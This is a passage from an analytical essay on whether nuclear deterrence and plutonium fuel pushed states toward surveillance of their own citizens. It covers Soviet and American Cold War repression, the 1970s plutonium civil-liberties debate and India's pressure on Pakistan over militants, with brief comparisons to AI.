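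Andrei Sakharov had the same protection for a while. He was one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and worked at Arzamas-16 for 18 years. In 1968 he wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and warning against missile defences, which he thought would make nuclear war more likely. After it appeared abroad, the government barred him from secret work but did not arrest him. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, officials refused to let him collect it, saying he knew state secrets. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, they sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where the KGB watched him constantly and stole his manuscripts. Mikhail Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in December 1986.

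The secrecy of Sakharov's former work gave officials a pretext for keeping him in the country, but they punished him for his politics. They were harsher on dissidents who had never worked on weapons, and sent many of them to labour camps or psychiatric hospitals.

For most Soviet citizens, the terror was far worse before the nuclear stalemate. The state executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and some 2.5 million were in labour camps and colonies when Stalin died in March 1953. His successors released over a million of them within months. By the 1970s political prisoners probably numbered in the thousands.

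Soviet control became milder but remained widespread. The KGB often called people in for a "prophylactic" talk, in which an officer warned them about their behaviour without charging them. In 1975 the KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported to the party leadership that about 63,000 people had been warned in 1971–74 and roughly 2,400 prosecuted. This preventive policing of ordinary people took place under full mutual deterrence, but it had replaced much harsher repression, and the party had policed opinion since 1917.

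### Comparing the dates

The Soviet Union became vulnerable to nuclear devastation before the United States did. American bombers could have devastated Soviet cities by the early 1950s. By the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union had a few bombers that could reach the United States, and during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 it had at most a few dozen long-range missiles. Mutual assured destruction followed in the mid-1960s.

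| Period | Nuclear balance | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | American monopoly | Loyalty programme begins | Stalinist terror; first closed cities |
| 1949–55 | Soviet bomb, but little ability to reach America | Loyalty rules tighten; dismissals peak | Mass releases from camps after Stalin's death |
| 1956–64 | Soviet threat to American cities grows | Courts limit loyalty checks; COINTELPRO begins | Cultural thaw, with continued arrests |
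| 1965–75 | Mutual assured destruction | Surveillance of protest grows, then comes to light | Trials of dissidents; KGB warnings |
| 1976–89 | Mutual assured destruction | New legal limits on surveillance | Sakharov exiled, then freed; censorship loosens |

The simple claim that deterrence causes repression fits this history poorly. The worst repression in both the United States and the Soviet Union came before mutual assured destruction, and much of the worst Soviet repression came before anyone had nuclear weapons. American courts widened political freedom as the nuclear danger grew. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences for the leaders of the Communist Party, but by 1957 it was making such convictions much harder to obtain. In 1967 it struck down a law that barred members of Communist organisations from any job in a defence plant, and in 1969 it protected even the advocacy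 of violence unless a speaker was inciting imminent lawless action.

The Court was more cautious about the loyalty programme. Rackow shows that it ruled mostly on narrow procedural points. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), for example, it held that agencies could use summary dismissal only for jobs that affected national security, but it did not change the grounds for dismissal. The decision still protected most federal workers from the harshest procedure at a time when Soviet bombers were becoming able to reach the United States.

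Mutual assured destruction does not easily explain the surveillance of American protesters, although the two arrived at about the same time in the late 1960s. The surveillance grew in response to Vietnam and riots at home, and it shrank in the 1970s while the Soviet arsenal was still growing. It rose and fell within ten years, while mutual assured destruction lasted for 25. The Church Committee found that most of the activities it examined occurred during some foreign or domestic crisis, from the search for Nazi agents before the Second World War to the anti-war protests.

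Deterrence may still have contributed indirectly. Rivals that were afraid to fight each other directly fought through smaller allies, and some historians think the new Soviet bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean attack in 1950. The Korean War helped bring harsher loyalty rules, and the Vietnam War led to the surveillance of protesters. If the stalemate between the superpowers made such wars more likely, it was partly responsible for repression at home. This effect is hard to measure because the superpowers might have fought over Korea and Vietnam even without nuclear weapons.

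Two countries are also a very small sample, and other causes changed at the same time. Stalin's death probably affected Soviet citizens more than nuclear missiles did. In the United States, voters, judges and journalists changed their minds about how dangerous the Communists were. The Cold War cases also test only part of the argument about AI, because neither government was mainly worried about a lone attacker whom no threat could stop, or about retaliation for a private citizen's actions. The US government feared Communists because it thought they served the Soviet government, which could be deterred.

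### The garrison state

In 1941, before the atomic bomb existed, the political scientist Harold Lasswell made a much darker prediction in his article "The Garrison State". He argued that aerial bombing exposed civilians to the same danger as soldiers, so governments would have to organise everyone for war. "Specialists on violence" would take over from businessmen and politicians, and would rely on propaganda, compulsory work and the suppression of opposition. Nuclear missiles made civilians even more vulnerable than Lasswell imagined, so his theory implies that the Cold War should have turned America into a garrison state.

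Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, argues that Americans' distrust of government kept the United States from becoming a garrison state. The state grew, but much less than many influential people thought it would have to. Friedberg examines five areas from 1945 to about 1961: taxes, conscription, arms production, military research and the industries that supported defence. In each, officials and politicians seriously considered plans that would have given the government more power, but chose milder ones. Congress and the president could block each other's plans, and opponents could discredit a proposal by calling it "statist". Several presidents and senior officials also disliked big government.

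The rival explanation is that nuclear weapons made a powerful state unnecessary. The political scientist Stephen Krasner, whom Friedberg quotes, wrote that nuclear technology allowed a country to have the world's most formidable military "even with a weak government". If so, deterrence may have reduced control at home, because a country that relies on missiles needs fewer conscripts and less control over its factories. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union had the same weapons and kept a huge army and a command economy. The Soviet case shows that nuclear weapons did not force a state to shrink, but they could still have allowed one to stay small if its people wanted that.

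Friedberg's evidence is about money, soldiers and factories, so it cannot settle whether distrust of government also protected dissenters. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because the American government could ruin a diplomat's career even though it was too weak to direct industry. Many conservatives who opposed higher taxes and a bigger bureaucracy also demanded tougher loyalty checks, which cost little and affected people they disliked.

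The literary scholar Elaine Scarry sees a different danger in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). In an ordinary war, a leader needs a legislature to approve the fighting and many people to do it, and either can refuse. A president with nuclear weapons can kill millions of people with the help of a few officers, without consulting anyone else. Scarry concludes that these weapons are incompatible with democratic government. The president does not need to watch or police the population to gain this power over whether it lives or dies.

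Scarry describes a real concentration of authority, since American law lets the president order a nuclear strike alone. Nuclear weapons are less clearly to blame for the wider decline of Congress's control over war. American presidents fought conventional wars in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration of war, using hundreds of thousands of conscripts. But if Scarry is right even just about nuclear war, the amount of surveillance is a poor measure of what deterrence does to a democracy, because citizens could keep their privacy and still lose their say over whether to use nuclear weapons.

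### What happens in countries with threatened borders

Gibler (2010) compares many countries in *Outside-In* and argues that a serious threat to a country's territory makes opposition politicians rally behind the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader then uses this support to remove "veto players", the institutions or parties that can block policy changes. Gibler finds this centralisation where a country's homeland is in dispute, but other kinds of international conflict do not have the same effect.

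The type of threat matters because people fear occupation, and because defending land takes a large army that the government can also use against its opponents. In *The Territorial Peace*, Gibler uses surveys from 36 countries to show that people are less tolerant of those who don't conform where neighbours threaten their country's territory.

In *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, Karreth, Tir and Gibler extended the work to the survival of democracy. They estimated the territorial threat to every democracy with a land neighbour from 1946 to 2016, using a continuous scale instead of a record of wars. Democracies under high threat collapsed more often.

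*External Threats, Capacity, and Repression* (Artabe, Chapa and colleagues, 2023) studied repression directly in developing countries from 1980 to 2016. Its measure of threat combines six signs of danger, including rivalries, territorial claims, neighbours' military spending and the time since another state last targeted the country. The study compared each country with itself in other years to remove the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as culture. A rise of one standard deviation in threat was associated with a rise of 0.14 standard deviations in repression.

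The same study found that threatened governments also became better at raising revenue, which lets a state pay and supervise its police properly. This reduced abuse, but on the study's main measure it offset only about 6 per cent of the direct increase.

These results are limited in both size and meaning. Artabe and colleagues measured killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, so a government that watched its entire population without doing any of these things would score well. They left out the rich democracies. They also had to assume that threats come from outside, though a leader can start a dispute with a neighbour as an excuse for repression.

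The findings fit the American case only in part. A foreign threat did help the government tighten its rules in 1950, but Republicans did not rally behind Truman. They accused him of being soft on communism, and they applied much of the pressure for harsher checks. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, Myrick used congressional speeches and a survey experiment to test whether foreign threats bring Americans together, and found little sign that they do. In a divided democracy, a threat may increase repression because the parties compete to look tougher.

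Neither superpower seriously expected the other to occupy its homeland, so Gibler's theory would predict little centralisation from mutual deterrence alone. The theory gives more reason to worry about a nuclear power with a disputed border, where the same neighbour threatens both its cities and its land.

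## The 1970s forecast that plutonium fuel would bring a surveillance state

During the Cold War, critics of civil nuclear power argued that a free country could become a surveillance state even without a foreign enemy. If the electricity industry adopted plutonium fuel, they said, governments would have to watch anyone who might steal it, which could include almost the whole population.

### Why a few kilograms mattered

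Reactors that run on uranium make plutonium as a by-product, more than 200 kilograms a year in a large one. As Ayres (1975) explains in *Policing Plutonium*, a Harvard law review article, the plutonium is safe from thieves while it stays in the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that they would need massive lead containers to handle it. Reprocessing removes this protection by chemically separating the plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel. A company can then mix the plutonium with uranium and sell it as "mixed oxide" fuel.

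The industry's longer-term hope was the fast breeder reactor, which can make more plutonium than it consumes. According to *The Windscale Inquiry* (Parker, 1978), the report of a British public inquiry, uranium that would run five ordinary British reactors for ten years might run breeders of the same capacity for 600 years.

In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the nuclear industry, circulated a draft study of plutonium fuel for ordinary reactors. Staff at its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, projected in *Safeguarding a Domestic Mixed Oxide Industry Against a Hypothetical Subnational Threat* (1978) that by 2000 the plutonium fuel industry would add about 20 plants, hold 77 tonnes of plutonium and send out 2,400 shipments a year, or six or seven a day.

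Separated plutonium is deadly to inhale, but its radiation hardly penetrates the skin, so a thief could carry enough for a bomb by hand. After consulting weapons experts, a British Royal Commission under the physicist Brian Flowers concluded in *Nuclear Power and the Environment* (1976) that a private group could make a crude plutonium bomb with the force of a few tonnes of TNT, and possibly 100 tonnes or more. Ayres thought a thousand tonnes was possible. Thieves could also scatter plutonium as dust, using ordinary explosives or just the wind.

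American rules allowed for stocktaking errors of up to 0.5 per cent, so stocktaking could not rule out a slow theft by an employee. For a tonne of plutonium, that margin is 5 kilograms, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6.

### From loyalty checks to martial law

Environmental Action's magazine article *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?* (1974) had already claimed that Americans could not have both plutonium recycling and civil liberties. Ayres developed this claim into a legal argument that began with the workforce and extended to the whole population.

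The forecast starts with employees. In 1974 Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission require checks on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who handled plutonium. Ayres feared that employers would treat opposition to nuclear power as a sign of untrustworthiness. The energy company Kerr-McGee had recently made workers at its fuel plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, take lie detector tests, and had moved those who refused to menial jobs. The questions included whether they belonged to the union, had talked to newspaper reporters, had taken part in "anti-nuclear activities" or had had an affair with a colleague. These questions seem designed more to find allies of Karen Silkwood than to find a plutonium thief. Silkwood, a union activist, had been gathering evidence of safety failings at the plant before she died in a car crash in November 1974 on the way to meet a reporter.

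Vetting staff does nothing to stop outsiders, who would hide their intentions, so Ayres concluded that "everyone would be a potential suspect". An official study known as the Rosenbaum report recommended that plants be able to resist 15 trained attackers, up to three of them insiders, and that intelligence agencies infiltrate groups that might try to steal plutonium. The courts had set hardly any limits on informers. Wiretaps normally needed a warrant, but judges refused none of the 816 applications in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972.

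The government sometimes tapped phones without asking a judge, as it did at the New York headquarters of the Jewish Defense League, a militant group that campaigned against the Soviet Union's treatment of Jews. No evidence tied the league to a foreign government, but a federal court upheld the taps because the Soviet Union had threatened to retaliate against Americans in Moscow. This is a rare case of a court accepting a rival's threat of retaliation as a reason for a government to watch its own citizens, though the threat was to a few Americans abroad and did not involve nuclear war. An appeal court overturned the ruling in 1975, but Ayres had expected the lower court's reasoning to cover most plots to steal plutonium.

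Ayres thought a theft would give the government a compelling reason for "turning the country upside down" until it recovered the plutonium. Geiger counters were little use for finding well-wrapped plutonium inside a building, so the police would have to search homes one by one. The US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the particular place to be searched, but in 1967 the Supreme Court weighed the public's need against the intrusion and let building inspectors get warrants for whole areas. Ayres thought that the need to find a missing bomb would outweigh almost any intrusion.

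If the thieves announced that they had a bomb, the president might give the army control of the streets, impose a curfew and let military commissions try civilians. Ayres considered brutal interrogations inevitable if the thieves gave the government only a few hours.

Every step depends on judges giving way. Ayres expected them to make one exception after another, out of fear that protecting the wrong suspect might help to destroy a city. Ayres therefore wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to publish an assessment of civil liberties before it issued any licences.

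Vetting and infiltration could begin as soon as companies started trading plutonium, but citywide searches and martial law would require a theft or a credible threat. Ayres also conceded that a careful infiltrator would probably pass the loyalty checks, so a country might give up its liberties and still suffer the disaster.

### The American regulators' reply

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over in 1975 and commissioned a study from John Barton, a law professor at Stanford. Barton concluded that the worst threat was the general surveillance that might accompany plutonium fuel, and that emergency powers mattered less.

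When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the public reaction gave that view a limited test. People blamed the government for the confusion and showed no wish to give it more power. Barton (1981), in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, still held the view and expected a harsher reaction if foreign terrorists caused an emergency. Responding to Barton, the civil liberties lawyer John Shattuck (1981) also suggested that measures to prevent an attack might do more lasting damage than the response to one.

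The commission's staff were much less worried. In their 1978 report they estimated that about 21,000 guards and other workers would need clearance, less than a fifth of the number the military was then screening for work with nuclear weapons. Between six and 12 armed guards would travel with each shipment. Security would add only about 0.2 per cent to the price of electricity from the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Security Agency Study* (1976) had already found that a federal guard force, an idea most civil libertarians hated, was unnecessary because well-trained private guards could do the job equally well.

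The staff also said that the trade would require no extra surveillance of the public, because the FBI and other agencies would only check for threats to plutonium in the information they already collected. Two things weakened this assurance. The staff admitted that the FBI might look for more information if it heard rumours of an attack, and nobody knew how many rumours such a large trade would produce. The Attorney General's 1976 guidelines were also likely to leave the agencies with less information to check.

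### Flowers and the Windscale inquiry

Britain was already reprocessing fuel and had a prototype breeder at Dounreay in Scotland. Flowers supported nuclear power, which gave the Royal Commission's warning more weight. The commission thought the existing risks were small and found it hard to believe that Britain would accept widespread surveillance. It worried about "the next fifty years", a period that ended in 2026.

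Flowers argued that if Britain came to depend on plutonium, its security services would have to infiltrate dangerous groups and monitor both nuclear workers and members of the public. The commission most feared an "insidious growth in surveillance" as plutonium became more common. A single serious incident might then lead to measures that people would once have rejected but could no longer avoid because they needed the electricity. This argument explains better than Ayres does why a democracy might fail to stop the growth of surveillance. Each step would be small, and by the time the surveillance became intolerable, giving up plutonium would be too expensive.

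Environment secretary Shore (1977) promised Parliament that designers would build security into new plants, partly to limit the need for measures that threatened civil liberties. Leo Abse, an MP from Shore's party, warned of Orwell's *1984*. The government's White Paper added that the amount of surveillance would depend more on how common terrorism was than on how much plutonium was available.

A few weeks later the High Court judge Roger Parker opened a public inquiry into THORP, a proposed plant at Windscale (now Sellafield) in Cumbria that would reprocess British and foreign fuel. Parker heard evidence for 100 days and recommended that the government let the plant go ahead.

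Parker's chapter on terrorism and civil liberties is the fullest official answer to Flowers. Plutonium had moved within and between countries for more than 25 years without any known theft or threat by terrorists. Even Thomas Cochran, an American critic of reprocessing, agreed that technical measures could almost eliminate the danger, such as briefly irradiating new fuel rods so that thieves could not handle them. THORP would separate about 40 tonnes of plutonium, on top of 50 or more from older types of fuel, and nobody seriously argued that this alone would threaten civil liberties.

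A large breeder programme might do so, but Parker thought Britain could not decide on one for about 15 years. What people would accept then would depend on the alternatives, which might include a much lower standard of living. This does not really answer Flowers, who feared that the country would commit itself before the consequences became clear. Parker admitted that building THORP would make a larger commitment somewhat more likely. The inquiry also had little evidence about security, because Parker excluded anything that might help terrorists, including how the industry guarded plutonium and vetted its staff.

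Campaigners asked the government whether it would watch opponents of nuclear power. It replied that it would do so only if it had reason to believe their activities were "subversive, violent or otherwise unlawful". An official then defined subversion as threatening the state and intending to undermine parliamentary democracy "by political or violent means", a definition that could cover a peaceful campaign.

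Parker accepted that this was worrying but could "see no solution at all". Parker thought the state would have to watch some innocent people "if only to find out whether they are innocent or not", and suggested that people with destructive aims might campaign against surveillance in the name of civil liberties. That reasoning could justify watching almost any campaigner, although Parker rejected the suggestion that the objectors at the inquiry were trying to harm the country. Parker proposed that an independent person or body review the industry's security.

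### Klaus Traube and the "atomic state"

West Germany had already put an innocent man, Klaus Traube, under surveillance. Traube managed Interatom, the company building a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. He had met Hans-Joachim Klein through a lawyer. In December 1975 Klein took part in a terrorist attack on a meeting of oil ministers in Vienna. The domestic intelligence service feared that Traube might help terrorists attack a nuclear plant or obtain nuclear material. Around New Year 1976 its agents broke into his house and hid a microphone. They also told Interatom of their suspicions, and Traube lost his job.

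The magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in February 1977. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, at first defended it but accepted within weeks that the suspicion was unfounded. Traube became one of the country's best-known critics of nuclear power.

Fear of nuclear terrorism had led a democratic government to bug a man because of whom he knew, which is something like what Ayres had predicted. But Traube was a named suspect with unusual access, and Klein really was a terrorist. The operation shows how badly monitoring of insiders can go wrong, but it doesn't show that such monitoring spreads to everyone else.

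Robert Jungk's *Der Atomstaat* ("The Atomic State"), also published in 1977, made the larger claim that even peaceful nuclear power would lead to a new kind of tyranny, in which the state constantly checked workers and treated critics as security risks. American activists warned of a "nuclear police state" in Fifth Estate's *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977).

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner drew on Ayres and distinguished technologies that require a particular political order from those that are merely compatible with one. The atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. Plutonium fuel does not absolutely force a society to give up its liberties, but Winner thought people would find it reasonable to adapt their politics to the plants once they were running. This is more plausible than Jungk's claim but harder to test, because if a country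 kept its liberties, Winner could say it had resisted the pressure.

### The forecast fifty years later

The United States gave up the plan. President Ford said in October 1976 that reprocessing was no longer inevitable, and in April 1977 President Carter postponed it indefinitely. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then nuclear power was growing slowly, and companies saw little profit in reprocessing.

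Some of the predicted controls arrived anyway. Since 1991 federal rules have required people who work unescorted at American nuclear power plants to pass background and psychological checks, and supervisors to watch for troubling behaviour. These checks support the view Belin (1981) gave in *Response*, part of the discussion of Barton's paper, that nuclear power would conflict with civil liberties before any plutonium economy, because ordinary plants were already operating.

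Federal teams also searched for hidden nuclear material. In December 2005 *U.S. News & World Report* disclosed that they had secretly measured radiation, without warrants, at more than 100 Muslim homes, businesses, mosques and other sites around Washington. The monitoring began after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States had no plutonium industry to protect.

Britain ran the THORP reprocessing plant from 1994 to 2018 but never built a commercial breeder reactor. It now has about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, the largest stock in the world, and has used hardly any of it as fuel. In 1976 Parliament gave the Atomic Energy Authority's police broader rights to carry guns and let them pursue thieves of nuclear material anywhere. Their successor, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, has about 1,600 officers and staff, and most of the officers are armed. The officers' powers normally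 end 5 kilometres from a nuclear site, except when they are escorting or chasing nuclear material.

In October 2009 the *Guardian* reported from internal documents that this force could use informers and covert surveillance, and that anti-nuclear protesters were among its main targets. Plutonium had therefore helped create a police force interested in lawful dissent. But plutonium does not explain most of Britain's political surveillance. The Metropolitan Police set up its main undercover unit in 1968 because of protests against the Vietnam War. In the 1980s MI5 watched the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which opposed nuclear weapons, because it suspected communist influence. Undercover officers later infiltrated environmental groups protesting against coal.

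France came closest to a plutonium economy. Its plant at La Hague separates roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium in a typical year, and armed convoys take it about 1,000 kilometres to a fuel factory at Marcoule. About 20 reactors use the fuel. The threat was also real. In January 1982 the Swiss environmentalist Chaïm Nissim fired rockets at Superphénix, a large French breeder reactor then under construction. They did little damage, and Nissim admitted responsibility in 2003, after serving as a Green member of Geneva's parliament.

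French police have watched some nuclear protesters very closely. After violent incidents in 2017, they investigated opponents of a planned nuclear waste store at Bure, in eastern France. The news sites Reporterre and Mediapart revealed in 2020 that investigators had intercepted more than 85,000 conversations and messages while monitoring a few dozen people, most of them political activists. But France extended its wider surveillance powers in 2015, after the *Charlie Hebdo* attack and decades after plutonium was first carried on its roads.

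Japan reprocessed some fuel at home and sent much more to Britain and France. It owns about 45 tonnes of plutonium, most of it still in Europe. The private guards at Japanese nuclear plants carry no guns, though the police stationed armed units there after 2001. Japan did not require background checks on nuclear workers until the late 2010s, partly because of concerns about privacy. For decades, its vetting was therefore less strict than the vetting at American power stations that handled no separated plutonium.

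In all four countries, the big expansions of surveillance followed terrorism or political unrest. The comparison is rough, since intelligence agencies keep secrets and the countries have very different laws. But it supports the 1977 White Paper better than it supports Ayres or Jungk.

Governments needed to guard plutonium, like nuclear weapons, in only a few places. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever obtained enough for a bomb. The confirmed thefts have been small. In 2001, for instance, German investigators found that a worker at a closed reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe had taken home contaminated objects.

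This good record means that the more alarming half of the forecast has not been tested. Nobody knows how courts would respond if enough plutonium for a bomb went missing in a large city. Flowers was also writing about a country that depended on plutonium, whereas even France could replace its mixed oxide fuel with uranium.

### Whether the warning prevented the danger

Perhaps the surveillance state never appeared because the critics were wrong, or perhaps because governments heeded them. In the United States, Ford and Carter moved to stop the use of plutonium fuel mainly to keep other countries from making nuclear weapons, as India had shown it could in 1974. Civil liberties were not the official reason. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ended its review because of Carter's decision, although its staff believed they could protect the fuel without restricting liberty unacceptably.

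The critics may still have helped by causing a delay. The commission published a mostly favourable study of health, safety and the environment in August 1976, but it put off a final decision, partly because the president's Council on Environmental Quality had asked for a fuller study of theft and security. The staff had not finished that study when Carter spoke. If the commission had approved the fuel sooner, Carter might have had to close plants that companies had already begun to build.

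Fear of the atomic state probably mattered more in West Germany, where it became part of a mass protest movement. In 1979 the premier of Lower Saxony, Ernst Albrecht, rejected a large reprocessing plant at Gorleben because the public would not accept it. The industry abandoned another at Wackersdorf in 1989. Builders finished the breeder reactor at Kalkar, but it never started up. The protesters also objected to radiation, accidents and cost, so Jungk and Traube deserve only part of the credit.

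Britain and France both went ahead with reprocessing, so the warning cannot have prevented the danger there by stopping it. Neither country developed general surveillance as a result, so the claim that trading in plutonium would by itself create a police state looks wrong. The more modest predictions of vetting, armed nuclear police and the monitoring of some protesters came true.

Breeder reactors turned out to be too expensive, which made it easier for governments to keep plutonium at a few sites. Governments cannot count on cost to limit the spread of AI in the same way, since more than a billion people already use it.

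Governments still disagree about what to do with plutonium. In January 2025 Britain decided to convert its stock into a stable form and bury it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to make surplus plutonium from the American weapons programme available to private companies as reactor fuel. If that trade develops, the United States will face the choices about guards, clearances and surveillance that it avoided in 1977.

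## India, Pakistan and holding a state responsible for its militants

India has repeatedly threatened to attack Pakistan over the actions of armed groups on Pakistani territory. That threat has given Pakistan a reason to control those groups, whereas governments guarded plutonium for fear of thieves. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and their crises since then are the best available evidence on whether fear of a nuclear rival's retaliation makes a government police its own people.

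### In-group policing and spirals

Fearon and Laitin (1996) analysed a smaller version of this problem in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*. They asked why neighbouring ethnic groups mostly live in peace, even though people can often cheat a stranger from the other group who will not recognise them later. Their model has two kinds of equilibrium, meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. In a spiral equilibrium, one person's offence sets off a wider conflict between the groups, and fear of that conflict deters people from cheating. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the other group to identify and punish the offender.

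Suppose two villages have 100 traders each. Every month each trader makes one deal with someone from the other village, worth 1 to each of them, and a cheat can gain an extra 1. In the spiral equilibrium, all trade between the villages stops for three months after any cheating. A cheat would lose 3 to gain 1, so ordinary traders stay honest. But if someone cheats anyway, the 200 traders lose 600 in total. Under in-group policing, the cheat's own village fines the cheat 3 and trade continues. The fine deters ordinary traders just as well, without harming anyone else.

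Now suppose one trader will cheat once a year whatever the penalty. If the other village accepts a fine, trade continues much as before. If it stops trading, the cheat's village loses 300 each time. That village would then gain by spending up to 300 a year to prevent the offence, perhaps by watching all 100 of its traders. Collective retaliation therefore creates a much stronger reason for surveillance than a demand to punish the guilty afterwards.

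A government may also find its offenders useful, as India accuses Pakistan's army of doing in the disputed region of Kashmir. It then gains from suppressing them only if

n × p × C > K + U

Here n is the number of attacks that suppression would prevent each year, p is the chance that the victim state retaliates, C is the damage from retaliation, K is the yearly cost of policing, and U is what the militants are worth to the government. If n is 1, p is 0.5, C is 300, K is 60 and U is 100, the left side is 150 and the right side is 160, so the government leaves the militants alone. If p rises to 0.6, the left side becomes 180 and the decision reverses. India has tried something similar over the past decade by making retaliation more certain and more severe.

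### Four crises

| Attack | People killed | India's response | What Pakistan did about militants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament in Delhi, December 2001 | 9 | Massed troops on the border but did not attack | Banned five groups and arrested about 2,000 people |
| Mumbai, November 2008 | 164 | Diplomatic pressure | Detained the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba and prosecuted several suspects |
| Pulwama, Kashmir, February 2019 | 40 | Air strike near Balakot in Pakistan | Detained more than 100 people and took over 182 religious schools |
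| Pahalgam, Kashmir, April 2025 | 26 | Strikes on nine militant sites, then on air bases | Denied involvement and announced no comparable crackdown |

India blamed the 2001 attack on two groups based in Pakistan, Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed. Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, banned both on 12 January 2002, while Indian troops waited at the border. *Pakistan anti-extremist sweep casts wide net* (Ahmad, 2002) reports that within days the police had arrested 1,957 suspects and sealed 615 offices. A Lashkar commander in Lahore had told followers that Musharraf was criticising them "just for international consumption", but he was soon in a police cell himself, where he told colleagues that this time the action seemed serious.

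The crackdown was less serious than it looked. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Pakistan* (2002), a secret analysis written that week and since declassified, reports that Lashkar's parent organisation had already renamed itself Jamaat-ud-Dawa and that Jaish had also changed its name. Groups were moving their money into property and legal businesses, where a freeze on bank accounts would not affect it, and their offices to Pakistan's part of Kashmir, where they expected weaker enforcement. About 16 militant groups had bases there, and Musharraf banned only two of them. The Southeast Missourian's *India awaits Pakistani action to fight terrorists* reported that police also arrested at least 80 people from two groups outside the ban.

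Most of the detainees were free within months. In May 2002 gunmen killed more than 30 people at Kaluchak in Indian Kashmir, many of them soldiers' relatives, and war again seemed close. Musharraf promised the United States that militants would stop crossing into Indian Kashmir. Crossings fell for a time and then rose again. By the end of the year Lashkar's founder, Hafiz Saeed, was free too.

The United States had also been demanding Pakistan's help since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Musharraf had banned two sectarian groups even before that. But the timing of the arrests, and the militants' own explanations for them, suggest that India's threat of war had some effect.

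The aftermath of the Mumbai attack makes the military threat look less important. India did not mobilise for war, yet Pakistan detained Saeed under pressure from the United States and the UN. A court released him about six months later. The arrests after Mumbai were about as short-lived as those of 2002, although India threatened invasion only in 2002.

In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot after a Jaish suicide bomber killed 40 paramilitary police. Pakistan's crackdown afterwards fell mainly on Jaish. According to RUSI's *Pakistan Escapes the FATF Grey List*, it led to a modest wave of defections to Islamic State. Such defections complicate efforts to deter terrorism through governments. A militant group that depends on an army for shelter and money has something to lose, and the army can restrain it. Members who leave for Islamic State are closer to undeterrable.

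### Terrorism as an act of war

After gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam, Indian intelligence traced the attackers to Pakistan, according to *Operation Sindoor Declassified* (Shrivastav, 2026). India suspended a treaty on sharing river water and, on 7 May 2025, began striking Pakistan in Operation Sindoor. Pakistan denied involvement, offered to take part in a neutral investigation and struck back. The fighting ended on 10 May. Hours before the ceasefire, India told Pakistan that it would treat any future terrorist attack as an "act of war", according to The Tribune's *India to see terror repeat as ‘act of war’*.

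Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, says in Newslaundry's *New doctrine, old dangers* (2025) that the doctrine made explicit what India's raids in 2016 and air strike in 2019 had implied. Prime Minister Narendra Modi later told parliament that any terrorist attack on India would now have severe consequences (PMIndia, *PM addresses the Lok Sabha during a special discussion on Operation Sindoor*). In October 2026 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, promised an even stronger response next time (The New Indian Express, *Any future terror attack from Pakistan will draw stronger response*, 2026).

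India has not applied the doctrine automatically. In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. The government called it terrorism, and investigators suspected a network that included Indian doctors, but India did not attack Pakistan. Singh has since complained that lone attackers and "white-collar terrorism" make radicalised people harder to identify. India has to police such threats within its own borders, even if it also threatens Pakistan.

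There is little sign that the doctrine has persuaded Pakistan to dismantle the groups. An Indian official quoted in *Operation Sindoor effect* (Nanjappa, 2026) thinks Pakistan has instead hidden its role by using al-Qaeda and Islamic State to handle recruits and by trying to build home-grown groups inside India. The official is not neutral and offers no proof, but a rational sponsor would act this way, since hiding its role lowers p while preserving whatever benefit it gets from the militants. In *India's Bold New Doctrine*, Shivane (2025), a retired Indian general, had already asked whether the new policy could curb a proxy war that relies on deniability.

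Pakistan makes similar accusations against its neighbours. In June 2026, after an attack on a paramilitary force in Karachi, it blamed Afghan territory and nationals and carried out strikes along the border, according to Outlook India's *Pakistan Says 29 Militants Killed as Border Strikes Trigger Diplomatic Row* (2026). In December 2026 it accused India of backing militants who killed nine people at the Reko Diq mine in Balochistan. India called the accusation baseless, according to the Free Press Journal's *‘Storm Brewing?’* (2026). If India may treat a militant attack as an act of war, Pakistan can claim the same right. Pakistan's envoy told the UN in October that India now claims it can strike "on any pretext it can manufacture", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns UN of India's false flag op* (2026).

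### The grey list

Pakistan's most lasting action against militants came more from financial pressure. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list", which makes banks and investors wary. It can also move them to a blacklist, which cuts them off further.

The task force pressed Pakistan throughout 2017 to freeze the assets of Saeed's organisations, according to Law360 (2018). It put the country on its grey list in June 2018 and gave it 27 conditions to meet. In February 2020, days before the task force met in Paris, a court gave Saeed two concurrent prison terms of five and a half years, Small Wars Journal reported. In April 2022 another court sentenced him to 33 years. A writer in The Express Tribune (2022) saw a clear link between that sentence and the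 task force's decision to send the inspectors whose visit could end the listing. By then the number of conditions had risen to 34. Pakistan met them all and left the list in October 2022.

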